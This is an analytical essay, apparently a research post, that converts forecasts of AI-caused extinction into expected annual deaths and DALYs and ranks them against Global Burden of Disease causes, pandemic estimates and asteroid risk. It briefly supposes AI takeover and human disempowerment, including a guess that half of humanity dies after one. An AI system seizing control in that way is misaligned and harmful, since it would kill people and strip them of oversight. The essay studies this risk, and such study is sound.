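- If it kills only the oldest people, it costs about 14 billion.
- If it kills only adults aged 20 to 39, as a war might, it costs about 49 billion.
- If it kills only the youngest children, it costs about 71 billion.

The number of years of life lost differs by a factor of five between the highest and lowest cases, although the number of deaths is the same. A pandemic that mainly killed old people would be near the lower end. Assuming equal shares would be almost right for a war that mainly killed young adults.

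The average loss also depends on when the extinction happens. The world's population is ageing, so an extinction in 2080 would take fewer years of life per person than one in 2026. The drop is much larger if the calculation includes only people alive today. In 2100 the youngest of them will be about 74, with nearly 18 years left by GBD's table. The reference case's 1.3 million expected deaths in that group for 2100 would therefore amount to at most about 23 million YLL.

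### Lewis's estimate of the years at stake

The best-known calculation of this kind is Lewis's 2018 estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. It counts only people who already exist and has three steps:

1. There were 7.6 billion people alive, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years.
2. If everyone died tomorrow, the average person would lose 70.5 − 38 = 32.5 years.
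3. The total loss would be 7.6 billion × 32.5 = 247 billion years.

Lewis called the second step very naive, and it is wrong to use life expectancy at birth, 70.5 years, because that is too low for a person who has already reached 38. With the actual death rates used above, the average person alive today can expect to reach almost 80, about six years more than life expectancy at birth under the same rates.

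The error is clearest at older ages. Someone aged 75 would have 70.5 − 75 = −4.5 years left, and in Lewis's average these negative years offset some of the years lost by the young. *Years of life lost* describes the same subtraction as an established method for individual causes of death in Germany, where life expectancy at birth was 83.4 years for girls. By that method, a woman who dies at 60 loses 23.4 years, whereas GBD's table gives about 30.

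Lewis could still have based his calculation on a single average person if he had looked up remaining life expectancy at the mean age. GBD's table gives about 55 years at age 34.3, close to the 55.4 from the full calculation, because remaining life expectancy falls almost linearly with age.

His mean age is also too high. The mean was about 34.3 in 2026, and the median age rose by about two years between 2018 and 2026. If the mean rose by a similar amount, it was between 32 and 33 when Lewis wrote. Correcting the mistakes one at a time gives:

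| Calculation for 2018 | Years lost per person | Years lost in an extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's original | 32.5 | 247 billion |
| Mean age changed to 32.5 | 38 | 289 billion |
| Actual remaining years at each age | about 45 | about 340 billion |
| GBD's standard table | about 57 | about 435 billion |

The last row is the one to compare with GBD's disease figures, and it is about 75% higher than Lewis's total. Lewis's total is closer to the years people would really have lived, but it is still more than a quarter too low.

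Lewis spread his 1% risk of extinction evenly over the century, at 0.01% a year. His total therefore implies about 25 million expected years lost in 2018, and the corrected total with GBD's table implies about 43 million. He doubted that the risk was even and thought it was plausibly lower in 2018 than later in the century, which would make spending in 2018 less valuable.

He used the total to estimate the cost of saving a year of life. He assumed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce the risk by 1% in relative terms, a figure he took from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. His model treated several inputs as uncertain and gave a cost between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. The corrected totals would lower the mean to about $6,600 using actual remaining years of life, or about $5,200 using GBD's table.

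Neither correction changes Lewis's conclusion that preventing extinction compares badly with the best global health programmes but well with extra health spending in rich countries, even if only existing people count. The cost per year of life saved depends much more on the size of the risk and on the assumption that $1 billion would cut it by 1% than on the choice of life table. Lewis acknowledged that the size of the risk and the ease of reducing it could each differ tenfold from his assumptions.

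In the comments on Lewis's essay, a reader described an earlier model that assumed 9.8 billion people in 2050 and a loss of 25 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per death, for a total of 245 billion. A QALY is a year of life weighted by the person's health during that year. The total is close to Lewis's 247 billion by coincidence, because the model has more people who each lose fewer years. The figure of 25 looks much too low, because at today's actual death rates a person has 25 years left at about age 56, and the average person in 2050 will be considerably younger than that.

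### When disability matters

DALYs also include years lived with disability (YLD), but a quick extinction adds almost none. Suppose an engineered disease kills everyone after two weeks of illness with a disability weight of 1, the same as death. Each person would add 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.04 YLD, compared with 55 YLL. Even a year of illness at a weight of 0.5 would add less than 1%. The reference case's 485 million YLL therefore equal about 485 million DALYs.

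A slow decline would add more YLD, but it would also let people live longer. If everyone spent ten years in poor health with a disability weight of 0.5 and then died, each person would incur 5 YLD but nearly ten fewer YLL, because they would die ten years later. The total would be about 51 DALYs per person, slightly less than for a sudden extinction.

Years lived with disability (YLD) matter much more when many people survive. If a catastrophe killed 31% of humanity, the average that Clauset's power law gave for events killing at least a tenth, the 2.6 billion dead would lose about 143 billion years of life. If each of the 5.7 billion survivors then lived for ten years with a condition with a disability weight of 0.2, about as severe as blindness in the 2010 edition of GBD, that would add 11 billion YLD, or 8%. If the condition lasted the rest of their lives, about 45 years on average, it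 would add 52 billion, or 36%.

A permanent loss of human control without widespread illness might add no DALYs. Disability weights measure losses of health, so people who lived long, healthy lives under the rule of an AI system would have no YLD, even though most definitions of existential catastrophe would include their situation. Giving disempowerment a disability weight therefore cannot convert forecasts of "extinction or disempowerment" into DALYs unless the forecaster also says how disempowerment would affect people's health.

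DALYs also treat every lost year as one of perfect health, although people would have spent some of that time in poorer health. In 2023 the world's 8.1 billion people had 0.99 billion YLD, or about 12% of a healthy year lost per person. The loss is larger in old age. In 2016, a 65-year-old woman could expect to live 18.6 more years, equivalent to 13.9 years in full health.

Subtracting this ill health would lower the actual loss in an extinction from about 45 years per person to about 40 healthy years. Lewis expected a similar adjustment to his own estimate to be modest, because halving the total would require the average survivor to live with a disability weight of 0.5, roughly the level he associated with major depression or blindness.

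GBD does not make such a subtraction for any cause of death. If it did, a disabled person's death would count for less than the death of a healthy person of the same age. Its YLL measure the distance from an ideal in which everyone lives a long life in full health, whether the death is from cancer, a car crash or AI.

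## Where AI risk ranks among the leading causes of death and disease

In the reference case, AI causes an expected 8.7 million deaths and 485 million DALYs in 2026. Ranking AI against the major diseases requires annual deaths and DALYs for each.

### The largest causes in 2023

The "Level" column below gives each cause's place in GBD's hierarchy, in which Level 2 covers broad clusters and Level 3 covers single diseases. Brackets show GBD's 95% uncertainty intervals.

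| Cause | Level | Deaths, 2023 (millions) | DALYs, 2023 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | – | 60.0 (59.0–61.2) | 2,800 (2,570–3,080) |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 2 | 19.2 | 437 |
| Cancers | 2 | about 10.4 | about 271 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3 | about 9 | 193 (176–209) |
| Stroke | 3 | about 7 | 157 (141–172) |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 3 | about 3.7 | about 80 |
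| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 3 | 2.50 (2.24–2.81) | at least 98 |
| Diabetes | 3 | about 1.7 | 90.2 (75.2–107) |
| Neonatal disorders | 3 | about 1.6 | at least 146 |
| Road injuries | 3 | about 1.2 | about 65 |
| Tuberculosis | 3 | 1.01 (0.81–1.24) | at least 37 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3 | 0.83 (0.73–0.96) | at least 40 |
| Malaria | 3 | about 0.7 | about 55 |

The DALYs for heart disease, stroke and diabetes come from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, and the death counts for pneumonia, tuberculosis and HIV come from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*.

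"At least" means the figure includes only years of life lost, not years lived with illness. The missing part is small for pneumonia, which usually kills or passes within weeks. It is larger for neonatal disorders, because some babies survive with lasting disabilities.

The death counts for heart disease and stroke are estimated from their death rates. GBD's 60.0 million deaths from all causes correspond to an age-adjusted rate of 701.5 per 100,000 people, so each point of the rate represents about 86,000 deaths, and slightly more for diseases of old age. The rate is 99.8 for heart disease and 75.9 for stroke. The death count for neonatal disorders is the 146 million years lost divided by the 89 years lost with each newborn's death. The rows for COPD, road injuries and malaria, and the death count for diabetes, are rounded values from the 2021 edition and may have changed by several per cent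 since.

The table also leaves out conditions such as low back pain, depression and anxiety, which kill few people but would rank high on a list of DALYs because they disable many.

### Where four forecasts fall

The next table converts four probabilities of AI-caused extinction and ranks each among the individual Level 3 diseases. The first two are the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The third is the reference case, and the fourth is Hinton's estimate of 10% within ten years.

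| Probability of extinction | Yearly hazard | Expected deaths (millions) | Expected DALYs (millions) | Rank by deaths | Rank by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | 0.4 | 23 | outside the top 20 | below every disease in the first table |
| 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 3.2 | 180 | 4th | 2nd or 3rd |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.105% | 8.7 | 485 | 1st or 2nd | 1st |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 87 | 4,850 | 1st | 1st |

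The last row is larger than the world's total yearly toll in both deaths and DALYs. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure should therefore think that AI is a bigger threat to the average person's life this year than all diseases, accidents and wars combined.

The reference case, a constant 10% extinction risk over a century, has about as many expected deaths per year as ischaemic heart disease causes. This is nearly the same as having a pandemic the size of COVID-19 in 2021 every year. According to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, COVID-19 killed 9.42 million people in 2021, its worst year, and 18.0 million from 2020 to 2023.

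At the experts' 3% extinction probability, AI ranks between COPD and lower respiratory infections by expected annual deaths. By DALYs, it ranks just below heart disease and above stroke. It might also rank below neonatal disorders, which account for 146 million years of life lost through death, if disability among survivors adds more than 34 million.

The superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction from AI converts to about half as many expected deaths per year as COVID-19 caused in 2023, when it killed 797,000 people and ranked 20th among GBD's causes of death. AI would rank well below tuberculosis and HIV, with about five times as many expected deaths as the 77,000 from syphilis.

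### Why AI ranks higher by DALYs than by deaths

Each person killed in an extinction would lose an average of 55.4 years of life. Cardiovascular diseases cause about 23 DALYs per death and cancers about 26. AI's burden relative to cardiovascular disease is therefore about 2.4 times as large in DALYs as in deaths. In the reference case, AI causes less than half as many expected deaths as cardiovascular disease but 11% more DALYs.

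Infections kill more young people, so AI risk rises less relative to them when the measure changes from deaths to DALYs. The average death from tuberculosis loses 37 years of life, compared with 39 for lower respiratory infections and 49 for HIV. The average for GBD's group of communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases is 54 years, almost the same as for a death in an extinction.

Compared with diseases that mainly kill small children, AI ranks lower by DALYs than by deaths. Malaria, for example, causes nearly 80 DALYs per death. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1% over 100 years, the expected toll is 0.83 million deaths and 46 million DALYs a year. AI would then rank above malaria by deaths (0.83 million against 0.7 million) but below it by DALYs (46 million against 55 million).

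Diabetes causes about 53 DALYs per death, even though it mostly kills older people, because many patients live with its complications for decades. AI's rank relative to diabetes is about the same whether measured by deaths or DALYs. A disease that disables people without killing them can rank above AI only by DALYs.

### Broad groups and single diseases

AI's rank depends on which level of GBD's cause hierarchy the list uses. At Level 1, non-communicable diseases caused 1,800 million DALYs (1,630–2,030 million) and the communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional group caused 681 million (642–736 million), leaving about 320 million for injuries. Level 3 instead has 141 causes of death.

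| Level of the list | Reference case, by deaths | Reference case, by DALYs | Experts' 3%, by deaths | Experts' 3%, by DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: three broad groups | 3rd | 3rd | last | last |
| Level 2: 22 clusters | 3rd | 1st | 5th or 6th | 3rd at best |
| Level 3: single diseases | 1st or 2nd | 1st | 4th | 2nd or 3rd |

Under the experts' estimate, AI's DALY rank at Level 2 is imprecise because several clusters have burdens close to its 180 million DALYs. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, for example, caused 157 million years of life lost, which excludes years lived with disability.

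AI's first place at Level 2 in the reference case is also fragile, because the AI figure is for 2026 and the cardiovascular figure is for 2023. DALYs from non-communicable diseases grew from 1,450 million in 2010 to 1,800 million in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. If DALYs from cardiovascular disease grew at the same rate, they would reach about 460 million by 2026, only 5% below the AI figure.

There are good reasons to use either level. *Limited alignment of publicly competitive disease funding with disease burden in Japan* compares research funding with burden across the 22 clusters because they are easier to interpret for policy than the 359 diseases and injuries in the 2017 edition of GBD. A funder choosing between a heart drug and a stroke drug would need the longer list.

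AI's rank also depends on how broadly the cause is defined. "Extinction caused by AI" covers every route by which it might happen, so comparing the total with a single disease favours a high rank. If the reference case's 485 million DALYs came from four equally likely routes, each would account for 121 million, which is less than stroke and more than lower respiratory infections. Level 4 divides diseases in this way, splitting the 1.01 million tuberculosis deaths into 908,000 from drug-susceptible strains, 95,500 from multidrug-resistant strains and 6,800 from extensively drug-resistant strains.

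The rules for assigning deaths to causes also affect the totals. For 2023, GBD's researchers counted about 210,000 deaths of people with both HIV and tuberculosis as HIV deaths. Counting them as tuberculosis deaths instead would raise the tuberculosis total by a fifth, to 1.22 million, and cut the HIV total by a quarter.

### Ranking by death rate

GBD also ranks causes by age-standardised death rate, which is the death rate a population would have with a fixed mix of ages. This allows fair comparisons between years and countries, since an ageing population has more deaths from heart disease even if the risk at each age stays the same. The ranks quoted above, including COVID-19's 20th place, are based on this rate.

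Because extinction carries the same risk at every age, its rate is simply the yearly hazard multiplied by 100,000.

| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| AI, 10% over 10 years | 1,054 |
| All causes | 701.5 (690.2–714.9) |
| AI, 10% over 100 years | 105 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 99.8 (89.9–108.4) |
| Stroke | 75.9 (67.8–83.5) |
| AI, experts' 3% by 2100 | 39 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 31.6 (28.3–35.3) |
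| Diarrhoeal diseases | 14.2 (10.6–19.2) |
| Tuberculosis | 11.6 (9.2–14.4) |
| Stomach cancer | 10.3 (8.8–11.9) |
| HIV/AIDS | 9.9 (8.6–11.3) |
| AI, superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 |
| Measles | 2.2 (0.9–3.9) |

The reference case is just ahead of heart disease in DALYs but just behind it in deaths. The difference is well within the uncertainty interval for heart disease, so the two are effectively tied.

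Neonatal disorders have the highest age-standardised rate of years of life lost, but heart disease has the highest total because the world has many more old people than newborns.

Rates can also be used to rank AI among the causes of death in a single country. Conflict is a minor cause of death globally, but in 2023 conflict and terrorism killed 385.8 of every 100,000 people in Palestine and 70.1 in Ukraine, after adjustment for age. The reference case's rate of 105 is about a quarter of Palestine's rate and one and a half times Ukraine's.

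### Break-even probabilities

The ranking can also run the other way. Instead of choosing a probability and looking up its rank, one can ask how probable extinction would have to be for AI to match a given disease. For a yearly burden B and a period of T years, the break-even probability is

P = 1 − e^(−T × B ÷ S)

where S is what an extinction would cost, either 8.3 billion deaths or 460 billion DALYs. B ÷ S is the yearly hazard at which the two burdens are equal, and the rest of the formula turns that hazard into a cumulative probability.

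Heart disease causes 193 million DALYs a year. Dividing by the 460 billion DALYs that extinction would cause gives 0.042%, the annual extinction risk at which AI's expected burden would equal that of heart disease. At that rate, the probability of extinction over 100 years is 1 − e^(−0.042) = 4.1%.

| Cause | Break-even over 100 years, by deaths | Break-even over 100 years, by DALYs |
|---|---|---|
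| All causes | 52% | 46% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 21% | 9.1% |
| Cancers | 12% | 5.7% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 10% | 4.1% (3.8–4.4%) |
| Stroke | 8% | 3.4% (3.0–3.7%) |
| Neonatal disorders | 1.9% | at least 3.1% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 3.0% | at least 2.1% |
| Diabetes | 2.0% | 1.9% (1.6–2.3%) |
| COPD | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Road injuries | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Malaria | 0.8% | 1.2% |
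| HIV/AIDS | 1.0% | at least 0.9% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2% | at least 0.8% |

For small burdens, each million deaths a year corresponds to an extinction risk of roughly 1.2% per century, and each 10 million DALYs a year to about 0.2%.

Forecasts for other periods need to be converted to 100-year probabilities before they can be compared with this table. If the annual risk stays constant, the tournament experts' 3% by 2100 becomes 3.8% over 100 years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.49%. The experts' figure ranks between stroke and heart disease by DALYs, and the superforecasters' figure is below every row.

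The break-even probability is lower over shorter periods. Over ten years, AI would cause as many expected DALYs as heart disease at an extinction probability of 0.42%, and as many as all cardiovascular disease at 0.95%. Hinton's 10% implies a hazard 25 times as high as that needed to match heart disease.

The break-even approach separates the part of the question that can be answered with GBD data from the part that can't. Someone with no firm estimate of the risk may still be confident that it is above or below 1% per century, which is enough to say whether AI ranks above or below HIV and tuberculosis on this measure. The exact probability matters only for estimates within a few percentage points of a break-even value.

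High systolic blood pressure, the largest of GBD's risk factors, accounted for 8.4% of all DALYs in 2023, or about 235 million. AI would match that burden at an extinction probability of 5.0% per century. A risk factor's burden overlaps with those of the diseases it causes, so high blood pressure belongs on a separate list from heart disease and stroke.

Even if the risk of extinction stayed constant, its rank would change as the burden of each disease rose or fell. HIV killed 1.49 million people in 2000, which would correspond to a break-even probability of 1.8% per century at today's population, compared with 1.0% for its present toll. DALYs from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases fell from 874 million in 2010 to 681 million in 2023, lowering the group's break-even probability from 17% to 14%. Over the same period, age-standardised DALY rates rose by 26% for depression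 and 63% for anxiety.

### Which choice moves the result most

Each row below changes one choice and keeps everything else the same. Rows start from the reference case unless another forecast is listed.

| Choice | Low alternative | High alternative | Result, low to high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the risk falls, tournament experts | hazard up to 2030 | hazard 2030–2050 | 12 to 250 million DALYs | 22 |
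| Horizon of a 10% probability | 100 years | 10 years | 485 to 4,850 million DALYs | 10 |
| Whose probability, extinction by 2100 | superforecasters | experts | 23 to 180 million DALYs | 8 |
| Event that the 10% describes | catastrophe killing 31% | extinction | 150 to 485 million DALYs | 3.2 |
| Population, yearly average over the century | people alive today | projected population | 3.9 to 9.8 million deaths | 2.5 |
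| Average of the AI Impacts 2024 answers | median, 10% | mean, 18.3% | 485 to 930 million DALYs | 1.9 |
| Life table | world's actual death rates | WHO standard | 395 to 507 million DALYs | 1.3 |
| Formula for the yearly rate | P ÷ T | constant hazard | 460 to 485 million DALYs | 1.05 |

The three choices with the largest effects are who makes the forecast, what period it covers and how the risk is spread over that period. The choices that public-health researchers debate at length, such as the life table, have much smaller effects. If the reference case's DALYs changed by 30%, AI would still rank first against single diseases. Replacing the experts' probability with the superforecasters' would move AI from second or third place to below malaria.

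AI's rank depends heavily on the period considered. The experts' hazard up to 2030 puts AI below every disease in the first table, but their hazard for 2030 to 2050 puts it above heart disease.

The range could be wider, depending on which event the 10% describes. If it described a catastrophe that killed only a tenth of humanity, the result would be 48 million DALYs, a tenth of the reference case, assuming the same share of every age group died. If it described extinction or disempowerment, Greenblatt's guess that half of all people would die after an AI takeover would give 242 million DALYs, still more than heart disease.

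The choice of population affects only the averages over the century, not the ranking for 2026.

The AI Impacts row treats the answers as covering 100 years, although the question had no date. A longer period would reduce the mean and median results by the same proportion.

The effects multiply when several choices change together. Using the superforecasters' probability with the world's actual death rates gives about 18 million DALYs a year. Using Hinton's estimate with WHO's life table gives about 5,100 million, or about 280 times as many, and the change of life table accounts for a factor of only 1.3.

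### Disease intervals and forecast ranges

GBD's researchers calculate their intervals by drawing 250 plausible values for each quantity from their models and removing the lowest and highest 2.5%. Dividing the top of an interval by the bottom measures its width for any disease, and the same division shows how far apart the forecasts are.

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes | 59.0 million | 61.2 million | 1.04 |
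| DALYs from ischaemic heart disease | 176 million | 209 million | 1.2 |
| DALYs from diabetes | 75.2 million | 107 million | 1.4 |
| Deaths from tuberculosis | 0.81 million | 1.24 million | 1.5 |
| Deaths from multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 28,900 | 224,100 | 7.8 |
| Deaths from upper respiratory infections | 6,100 | 77,300 | 13 |
| Expected AI deaths, superforecasters to experts | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 8 |
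| Expected AI deaths, lowest to highest of the four forecasts | 0.4 million | 87 million | 216 |

The intervals for the major diseases are far narrower than the gaps between forecasts, but those for rare or poorly recorded causes are as wide as the gap between the tournament's two groups. GBD still includes a figure for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis despite its eightfold uncertainty, so uncertainty of that size does not by itself disqualify a cause from the list. The 216-fold range is much wider than any of these disease intervals.

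A GBD interval reflects the uncertainty in one estimate from one set of models, whereas the gap between superforecasters and experts compares only their medians and leaves out disagreement within each group. Some answers to the AI Impacts survey were 0%, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest has no upper limit.

GBD's intervals can also be too narrow, because they cover only errors that the models account for. Many COVID-19 deaths were recorded under other causes. For the 2023 edition, the researchers trained an algorithm to find unexplained jumps in deaths attributed to other causes from 2020 to 2022, and reassigned the share that tracked COVID-19 death rates to COVID-19. An interval calculated without that correction would not have reflected the error.

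Even so, doubling the width of every disease interval would hardly change AI's rank. In the reference case, AI's 485 million DALYs are more than twice the upper bound for heart disease, 209 million. At the superforecasters' probability, AI's 23 million DALYs are below the lower bound for tuberculosis, whose YLL alone are at least 29 million.

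## Comparing expected deaths with counted deaths

The rankings above compare a probability-weighted average of deaths from AI extinction with estimates of how many people diseases killed in 2023. The AI figure includes no deaths that have already happened, so readers may reasonably question whether the two belong in one table. Scientists have compared expected and counted deaths before, for asteroid impacts and pandemics.

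### Asteroids

The closest precedent is a table in the US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report on asteroids and comets that pass near Earth. Its committee listed expected deaths per year worldwide:

| Cause | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 |
| Asteroids | 91 |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 |
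| Air pollution | 2,000,000 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 |
| Tobacco | 5,000,000 |

No asteroid has killed a significant number of people in recorded history, so the 91 is an average over a very long time. Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute calculated it, and the method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many asteroids of each size exist, including undiscovered ones, from what telescopes have found so far.
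2. Multiply by the chance that any one of them hits Earth, on average about 1.6 in a billion a year.
3. Estimate the deaths from an impact of each size. From a diameter of 1.5 km, Harris assumed a global catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, rising to everyone at 10 km.
4. Multiply deaths by frequency and add up all the sizes.

*Minority Opinion* (Boslough 2010), a dissent printed in the same report, gives enough detail to check the result for the largest asteroids. Harris thought that about 30 asteroids wider than 1.5 km remained undiscovered. The chance that one of them hits Earth is 1 in 21 million each year. If an impact killed 10% of the 6.8 billion people then alive, expected deaths would be about 33 a year. Some of the 30 would kill more than 10%, which would raise the total. This fits Boslough's remark that about half of the 91 expected deaths a year come from asteroids above the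 threshold.

Before astronomers began searching systematically for large asteroids, the same method gave more than 1,000 deaths a year. By 2010 they had found nearly 85% of those wider than 1 km, and none had a significant chance of hitting Earth within a century. The search lowered the estimate without changing any asteroid's path. Each asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit Earth, and the 91 expected deaths a year reflect astronomers' uncertainty about the ones they haven't found. Expected deaths from AI could also fall or rise tenfold as people learn more about how advanced systems behave, even if AI causes no deaths in the meantime.

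The estimate has changed with each round of discoveries. According to GiveWell, NASA estimated in 2003 that the risk in 2008 would be about 150 deaths a year. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) describes surveys that find new objects every night, so the estimate of 91 is probably too high now.

The committee warned in a note to the table that its entries are of different types. The figures for sharks, earthquakes, traffic and HIV are based on past deaths and the assumption that they will continue at the same average rate. The asteroid figure comes from models, and the actual number of deaths will be zero in most years and enormous in extremely few.

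The committee also disagreed about which rows to include. A draft of the table listed a WHO estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change, but the steering committee removed it, explaining that it did not think a reliable estimate was available. Boslough reported two other reasons, that a climate debate might distract readers and that climate was irrelevant to asteroids. He argued that climate change was a better comparison than shark attacks because, like asteroids, it threatens everyone on the planet and could cause a global catastrophe.

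A ranking that includes AI has the same problem if AI is the only future catastrophe in it, because AI will look like the only one worth worrying about. Pandemics are the obvious catastrophe to add next, because researchers have already calculated their expected deaths.

### Pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, borrowed a method that insurers use for floods. They estimated a function r(s), the chance that a pandemic in a given year kills more than s of every 10,000 people. Expected deaths per 10,000 are the area under this curve:

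expected severity = ∫ r(s) ds

The economists estimate that moderate influenza pandemics cause 0.05 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year and severe ones cause 0.93. The total of 0.98 is about 720,000 deaths a year for the population of 2015, about 95% of them from severe pandemics. Six moderate pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed at least 1.1%, and an insurance model gave a pandemic of that scale a 0.5% to 1% chance each year. Multiplying these gives 0.55 to 1.1 deaths per 10,000 people a year, a range that includes the estimate of 0.93.

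A newer estimate is more than three times as high. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, put the average at 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, plus 26,000 from diseases such as Ebola. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times instead of fitting a curve to a few historical pandemics. For each outbreak, they drew the pathogen's properties at random and modelled its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel, vaccines and other countermeasures.

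Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the 2.5 million, more than twice the earlier figure, and new coronaviruses for 890,000. The 2025 version, a chapter in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, keeps these numbers. Madhav and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out bacteria, unknown pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases.

GBD 2023 coincidentally also has 2.50 million deaths from lower respiratory infections, so expected pandemic deaths would tie with that cause in a ranking by deaths. The simulations also give deaths by age. With the GBD life table used above, the average victim loses about 44 years of life, for a total of roughly 110 million years lost annually. That puts pandemics between stroke and diabetes by DALYs.

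*Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* (2016), a pstblog post whose author has no background in public health, adds a row for expected pandemic DALYs to GBD's figures. It multiplies a 3% annual chance of a pandemic by 62 million deaths and 49.58 lost years per death to get 92 million DALYs a year, about the same as neglected tropical diseases and malaria combined in 2013. But the 3% is based on all three twentieth-century pandemics (1918, 1957 and 1968), while the 62 million is the toll of one as bad as 1918. A 1% chance fits that toll better and gives about 31 million DALYs a year. Multiplying the probability of any AI catastrophe by the whole population is the same mistake.

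### COVID-19 against the averages

COVID-19 lets us compare these averages with a real event. According to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, it had the highest age-standardised death rate of any single disease in 2021. It also caused the most years of life lost that year, the only time since 1990 that neonatal disorders did not rank first. By 2023 it had dropped to 20th among causes of death.

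| Pandemic deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2021 | 9.42 million |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 0.80 million |
| COVID-19, average over 2020–2023 | 4.5 million |
| COVID-19, average over 1990–2023 | 0.53 million |
| Expected, influenza only (Fan and colleagues) | 0.72 million |
| Expected, all respiratory pandemics (Madhav and colleagues) | 2.5 million |

The toll for 2021 is 13 times Fan and colleagues' expected figure for influenza, 720,000 deaths a year, and nearly four times the newer estimate. The toll for 2023 happens to be close to the influenza figure. Over four years, COVID-19 killed 18.0 million people, which equals 25 years of expected deaths at the influenza figure or about seven years at the newer one. A table of counted deaths for 2019 would have listed none from COVID-19, while a row with 720,000 expected pandemic deaths would have put pandemics close to tuberculosis and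 HIV. The expected row could not have been used to predict when the next pandemic would come, but it would have been a better guide than the counted deaths to how much to spend on preparing for one.

Over the 34 years that GBD 2023 covers, COVID-19 deaths average only about a fifth of the 2.5 million expected each year, but this doesn't show that the estimate is too high. In the simulations, the 1.4% of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths. An outbreak of that size has roughly a 1 in 70 chance of starting in any year, so there is about a 60% chance that none would start in 34 years. The average would probably be this low even if the estimate were exactly right, though it could also be this low if the estimate were several times too high.

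Using the same simulations, Madhav and colleagues estimate a 2–3% annual probability of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. Their table gives 4.2% for at least 10 million deaths and 2.6% for at least 25 million, so GBD's total of 18 million corresponds to about 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic within 25 years is about one in two.

### Past deaths and future burden

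Last year's deaths from a steady disease are a good forecast of next year's, so it matters less than it seems that GBD describes a past year and the AI figure a future one. About nine million people died of heart disease in 2023, and a similar number will die of it this year. The National Research Council's table used counted deaths in this way, and its earthquake row averages four decades of very uneven years. Counted deaths are a bad forecast only for causes that come in spikes. The 2021 count of COVID-19 deaths would have been wrong by a factor of twelve as a forecast for 2023.

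The objection is stronger for comparisons over several decades, because disease burdens change. A rough projection assumes that the trends of 2010 to 2023 continue. DALYs from non-communicable diseases would then be 57% higher in 2050, and those from the communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional group 40% lower. For AI, the table below uses the UN's projected population and assumes that the average person would lose 51 years of life in an extinction in 2050, instead of 55, because the population would be older.

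| Cause | DALYs now (millions) | DALYs in 2050 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular diseases | 437 | 685 |
| AI, reference case | 485 | 505 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 300 |
| Stroke | 157 | 245 |
| AI, experts' 3% by 2100 | 180 | 190 |
| Malaria | 55 | 33 |
| AI, superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 | 23 | 24 |
| Tuberculosis | at least 37 | at least 22 |

The ranking changes. In the reference case, AI still ranks above every disease in the table but falls behind cardiovascular diseases as a group. The figure based on the experts' 3% drops from above stroke to below it, unless the calculation uses their higher hazard for 2030 to 2050, which gives about 260 million DALYs. The superforecasters' figure stays below malaria but now equals tuberculosis.

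Applying one growth rate to a whole group of diseases is crude. Diabetes has been growing faster than heart disease, for example, and malaria may not keep falling. IHME's forecasts to 2050 model each cause separately, so they are a better basis for ranking single diseases. But switching from one group of forecasters to the other changes AI's rank more than any plausible disease trend would.

### Totals and double counting

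GBD assigns every death to one cause, so deaths from all causes add up to 60.0 million. Adding 8.7 million expected AI deaths would give a total of 68.7 million, which no year's death count will match. It would also lower heart disease's share of all deaths from about 15% to 13%, although the same number of people died of it.

A ranking needs every row to use the same unit, but it doesn't need a total. The National Research Council's table has no total, and two of its rows, tobacco and air pollution, cover some of the same heart and lung deaths. The risk factors in GBD's list can't be summed either, because high blood pressure and smoking can contribute to the same stroke. AI can have its own row as long as nobody recalculates the shares of other causes.

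Double counting is a more serious objection, because GBD would record an AI-caused pandemic as infection and an AI-caused war as conflict. Expected deaths from AI extinction don't overlap with the deaths in GBD 2023, because nobody died in an AI extinction that year. Overlap appears when the table also lists expected deaths from other catastrophes.

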